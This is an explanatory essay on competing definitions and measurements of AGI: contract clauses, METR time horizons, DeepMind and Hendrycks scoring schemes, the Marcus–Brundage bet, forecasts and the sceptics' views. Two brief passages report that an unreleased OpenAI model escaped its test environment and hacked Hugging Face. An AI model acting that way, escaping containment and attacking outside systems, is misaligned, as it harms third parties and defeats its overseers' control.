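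Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the main terms. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%. Neither company explicitly announced that the AGI clause had ended, but Willison and The Verge both read the new terms that way. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

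The episode shows that when a lot of money depends on a vague definition, each party has an incentive to read it in its own favour, so both look for something that a court or an accountant could check. A profit threshold is easier to check than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from an advertising system that fails every ARC puzzle, and a laboratory that gave away a model able to do everything people find easy might earn nothing. An expert panel could judge intelligence directly, but it would need a definition to apply. The dates that the companies finally chose avoid the dispute because they don't refer to AGI. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, however, and the episode doesn't prove that AGI can't be defined.

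The easy-task criterion would also have made a poor contract term, because the parties could have disputed whether it had been met. If OpenAI had said that nobody had found a task that was easy for people but that its model failed, Microsoft could have hired a game studio to find one.

### How long can an AI work alone?

"Highly autonomous" is the part of the Charter's definition that researchers have come closest to measuring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does it with a time horizon: the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. An AI then attempts the same tasks without help, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time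 the person needed:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The exponent β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. Horizons are always given in human time, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon may need only 40 minutes for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

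Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80%. If both figures lie on one curve of METR's form, the curve is shallow, with a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so a user who wants much better odds has to choose much shorter tasks. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about five minutes at 95% reliability and about 20 seconds at 99%. These last two figures are rough because they assume the curve keeps its shape for very short tasks, where a few faulty or ambiguous tasks can distort it.

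Task length alone doesn't explain the gap. If an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of almost four hours (12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The reported figure is less than a third of that. So some fairly short tasks must be hard for the model for reasons other than their length, while it manages some long ones comfortably. For someone who wants to hand work to an AI, the right horizon depends on how serious a failure would be. A 50% success rate may be enough when a program can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, but not when the AI is paying invoices.

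There is no agreed time horizon at which a system counts as AGI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo came close to proposing one in 2023 with "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A system could be a one-minute AGI without being a one-month AGI. This replaces a single threshold with a scale, which fits Chollet's view that generality comes in degrees. But t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's figures come mainly from computer work with checkable results, so a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't make a model a 12-hour AGI.

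GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can have a long time horizon and still fail at tasks that are easy for people. It can do half of a set of tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, but it does much worse than ordinary people at the at-a-glance judgements in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Conversely, a model that could do anything an ordinary person can do in ten minutes, but lost track of any project after an hour, would have a short time horizon. It would still meet Chollet's criterion if "easy" tasks are short ones, as all of ARC Prize's have been.

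### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He wrote instead about "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He described a model that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It could use everything available to a remote worker, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It could take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together.

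The list is easier to check than the Charter's sentence because readers can check each property separately. Today's models already have several of them, including the remote worker's tools and the many copies. But the comparison with Nobel laureates is as vague as anything in the Charter, because "most relevant fields" leaves open which fields count. Unlike Chollet's theory, the list also includes the number and speed of copies, which depend on how many chips the developer owns, not on how efficiently each copy learns. These belong on Amodei's list because he was asking what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace, and a million fast researchers could do more than one.

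Nothing on Amodei's list for powerful AI requires a system to do well at tasks everybody finds easy. A model could outdo Nobel laureates in biology and still misjudge which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Conversely, a single, slow copy of an ordinary human mind would meet the easy-task criterion but fall far short of powerful AI. Huxiu reports that Amodei expects powerful AI between the end of 2026 and early 2027.

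### What depends on the definition for safety

One promise in OpenAI's Charter depends on what AGI means. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

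If Amodei's forecast is right, Anthropic is well inside the Charter's two-year window. OpenAI would have to act on its promise only if it accepted that powerful AI is AGI, that Anthropic is value-aligned, and that Anthropic will get there first. It could dispute the last point by citing Altman's prediction of an internal AGI by the end of 2026. And if Brockman is right that OpenAI's own model is already AGI, no other project can be first, and the promise has lapsed without ever taking effect. Under a stricter reading of the Charter's definition, the promise would still stand. OpenAI made the promise and also gets to choose the reading, as its board once did with the Microsoft clause.

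OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out the principles that now guide the company, neither defines AGI nor repeats the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment because a company can collaborate with a rival while still competing with it.

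Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term AGI and used measurable thresholds instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Regulators can apply these thresholds without having to define intelligence, but the thresholds can cover too much or too little. Better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, and a revenue threshold misses a small company with a very capable model. Brockman's announcement did not trigger a mandatory review before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review of the model was voluntary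 and that Europe has no review before release.

The companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers or speeding up AI research. These capabilities are more directly linked to harm than computing power or AGI is. A model could cross all of those thresholds while failing at easy visual puzzles, so waiting for Chollet's criterion before taking precautions would be a mistake. In 2026, OpenAI slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Altman explained on Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*.

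## What do test batteries, task lists and forecasts count as AGI, and who says it has arrived?

On one well-known scale, the first AGI had arrived by 2023. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the scale that year in *Levels of AGI*. It rates AI systems on how well they perform compared with people and on whether their abilities are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
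|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The writing checker Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
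| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

"General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that met Chollet's criterion could do whatever regular people find easy, which should be enough for Level 1. It might get no higher, because Level 2 compares the system with people who have the relevant skill. A system can also reach Level 1 without coming near Chollet's criterion. ChatGPT reached Level 1 in 2023, but a year later GPT-4o scored 5% on the ARC puzzles.

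The grid has no obvious place for a system that is expert at law and programming but poor at judging pictures. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the choice between "narrow" and "general" and proposed five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column called "broad". Neither change settles how many tasks count as "most", a word that the higher levels and OpenAI's Charter both depend on.

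### DeepMind's cognitive profile

DeepMind's newer proposal gives a system ten ratings instead of one level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. An AI and a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. Researchers would then calculate the share of people the AI outperforms in each faculty.

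Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median in even one of ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, and assuming normally distributed scores, about one person in eleven would pass. An AI that beat the median in all ten would therefore be more evenly capable than nearly everyone in the sample.

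Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that counts as AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even if a system scored at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They also lack many of the tests, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them. Huxiu reports a prize fund of $200,000.

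Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and the last author of the 2026 proposal, described a two-stage test in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI would first have to match people on a wide battery of cognitive tasks. People would then look for something that humans can do and the machine can't, and if they failed, Legg would for practical purposes call the machine AGI. The second stage is very close to Chollet's criterion, although Legg doesn't restrict it to tasks that are easy for people.

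*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a much harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He would train an AI only on knowledge available in 1910 and see whether it could develop general relativity. The AI could not have memorised the answer. But Einstein is the only person known to have passed, so a machine could fail and still match everybody else. It might also fail only because the writing available in 1910 was too little to train a modern model.

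### An average that contains a zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI Score", and 100% signifies AGI.

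| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

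The total more than doubled while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. If GPT-5 had been perfect at everything else, it would have scored 90% and still been unable to recall yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total could mislead, compare such a system to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores. Their definition wouldn't count it as AGI, because that requires 100%, but a headline reporting 90% would still mislead readers.

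*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes to penalise unevenness in the score itself, on the ground that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here each s is an ability score between 0 and 1, and a lower p makes weaknesses count for more. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 falls to 49% and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 15%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, and both models score 0%.

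That last result seems too harsh. Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He needed care for the rest of his life, but he could hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. A measure that gave him zero would be a poor measure of intelligence, even if it was a fair guide to whether he could hold a job.

Researchers also disagree about whether the zero reflects GPT-5's abilities or the way Hendrycks and colleagues tested it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions" that hide a missing memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, though they admit this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. An assistant that saves notes about its user and looks them up the next day might fail the first group's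 memory test and pass the second's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists memory conditions, weights and the rule for combining scores among the choices that the psychological theory leaves to whoever applies it.

Most well-educated people wouldn't score 100% either, because Hendrycks and colleagues define the top score as mastery of every tested area, including calculus. In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any AI would reach 100% within a year. The latest model they scored was GPT-5, so their results don't cover Astra.

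### Ten tasks and a bet

One of Hendrycks's co-authors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has money on a list of tasks. He made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which both men say would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four of the tasks as ones that might be expected of ordinary adults:

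- follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two more tasks, writing persuasive legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require an expert. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability. An AI would have to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

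Most of the tasks on this list are ones that hardly anyone can do, whereas Chollet chose tasks that anyone can do. An ordinary adult would manage four at best and lose the bet. An AI that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the last group to win. But an AI could win without being able to follow a film or learn a new game, provided it did the other eight. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but very few well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

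Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. When 54 people had made predictions, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 17% chance that Brundage would win.

Marcus wrote on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had urged for years. But he did not accept its ARC-AGI-3 result as proof of AGI, and he expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

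Two of the tasks look closer than his remark suggests. Astra can work out unfamiliar grid games without instructions, although the bet asks for almost *any* video game. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said an internal model had generated the proposed proof and Astra had put it into checkable form, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). One proof wouldn't meet the standard suggested in a later note to the bet, which is to test the proof task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and require success on all of them.

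The judges may also count more tasks than Marcus did, because they are supposed to include any task that is technically feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. The deadline is a year away, and the judges can take months after it to decide.

### How wording moves the forecasts

A small change in a question's wording can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do human work, and worded the question in two ways. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. Others estimated when machines could be built to do the work of every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the date for even odds was 2116.

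Both questions were about what would be possible, so slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap. The dates are also in the wrong order, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. A likely cause is that the second group first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made full automation harder to imagine. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap is a good reason to ask for the exact question behind any quoted date for AGI.

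Forecasting sites try to avoid the problem by setting precise conditions. One long-running Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions, and reach set scores on academic and programming questions. These conditions are much easier to judge than "human-level intelligence", but a system that could do everything else would not qualify until it had a robot able to build the car.

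Bond markets provide a more recent forecast, based on growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg in September 2026 that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to interest rates after inflation. If investors believed AI executives who talk of growth of 10% or more, these real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021 but remain far below that. Investors therefore don't seem to expect growth to explode soon, though they could be wrong, and an AI might meet Chollet's criterion without causing such growth.

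### Who says AGI has arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in Noema magazine in October 2023 that AGI was "already here". Earlier AI programs did one job each, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn from instructions given in the conversation. They admitted the models' flaws and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though modern computers are far better.

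This is the best argument for an early date, because it separates how general a system is from how well it performs, as DeepMind's grid does. But the comparison with ENIAC goes too far. ENIAC could in principle have run any program a modern computer can, given enough time and storage. Nobody has shown that the chatbots of 2023 could have done what Astra does, however long they ran.

The economist Tyler Cowen declared in April 2025 that o3 was AGI. He suggested asking it lots of questions and then asking yourself how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. That question is useful for anyone who keeps raising the standard for AGI, since most people in 2015 would surely have called o3 AGI after talking with it for an hour. But someone who only asks o3 questions may never come across the easy puzzles it failed.

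In September 2026, Greg Brockman said that when people look back on when AGI was created, "I think it's going to be about this time", and perhaps about Astra, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the definition was unsettled. He is right that eras often become clear only in retrospect. Bauschard points out that the first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones and still began the smartphone era. But because Brockman's claim depends on how people will see this period later, it is very hard to refute in 2026.

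Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, defining it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he called the milestone senseless on an August earnings call and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Eleven days later he announced that Astra had achieved AGI, and mentioned the Nvidia chips used to train it but not the billion-dollar company. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He obviously does, which is a reason to want evidence from someone else but doesn't make him wrong. Meeting his March test by building a billion-dollar company with AI would at least supply some. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the claim is hypothetical until somebody does that.

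Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test in September, so the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society's evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The other tests include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. The society cites strong results for Astra in mathematics and games, but only 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one of automating office work. Researchers had not tested Astra on some of the abilities the proposals require.

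The society also objects to adding up what different systems can do. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model, so it doesn't make Astra more general. This objection is decisive for anyone who defines AGI as one broadly capable mind, as Chollet and Hendrycks do. It is weaker against OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural.

### The case against asking

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that even people have general intelligence. He argues that evolution specialised us for our own world, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. For example, there are 2^(2^60) rules for sorting strings of 60 black or white dots into two groups. If the wiring of a human brain takes a few quadrillion bits to describe, there are far more of these rules than ways to wire a brain,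 so no person could learn more than a tiny fraction of the rules.

Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nearly all of LeCun's rules are patternless lists that nobody would need to learn, and people have invented chess, aircraft and quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for foraging. LeCun's argument refutes the idea of a mind that is good at everything, but it barely weakens Chollet's criterion, which only compares machines with people.

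Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that reaching AGI would have no immediate effects. A general-purpose technology like electricity changes an economy only as businesses reorganise around it, which takes decades, whereas the first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had obvious military consequences. If AGI means a capability, people can infer little from its arrival about what will happen next, and if it means an economic transformation, they will recognise it only long afterwards. Cowen, who thinks AGI is here, agrees that society will take a long time to use it properly.

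Events since then mostly support them. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's September announcement. But a technology can have some effects before businesses adopt it. OpenAI's unreleased model, for example, hacked Hugging Face. That incident depended on one dangerous skill, however, and people could see that it mattered without deciding whether the model was AGI.

Melanie Mitchell objects that scientists don't yet know how to measure what they are arguing about. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer. The interview recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. He failed when the psychologist Oskar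 Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, because he had been watching the questioner's face and posture for a sign to stop. A longer list of sums would never have revealed this. Mitchell's advice applies to every test battery in use, since an AI can also get the right answer by a method that won't work elsewhere.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should pursue more specific goals because AGI has so many competing definitions. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know how often the system misses tumours. Chollet's question is still worth asking as a way to find unexpected failures, because tests for a specific goal can reveal only the failures that somebody thought to test for.
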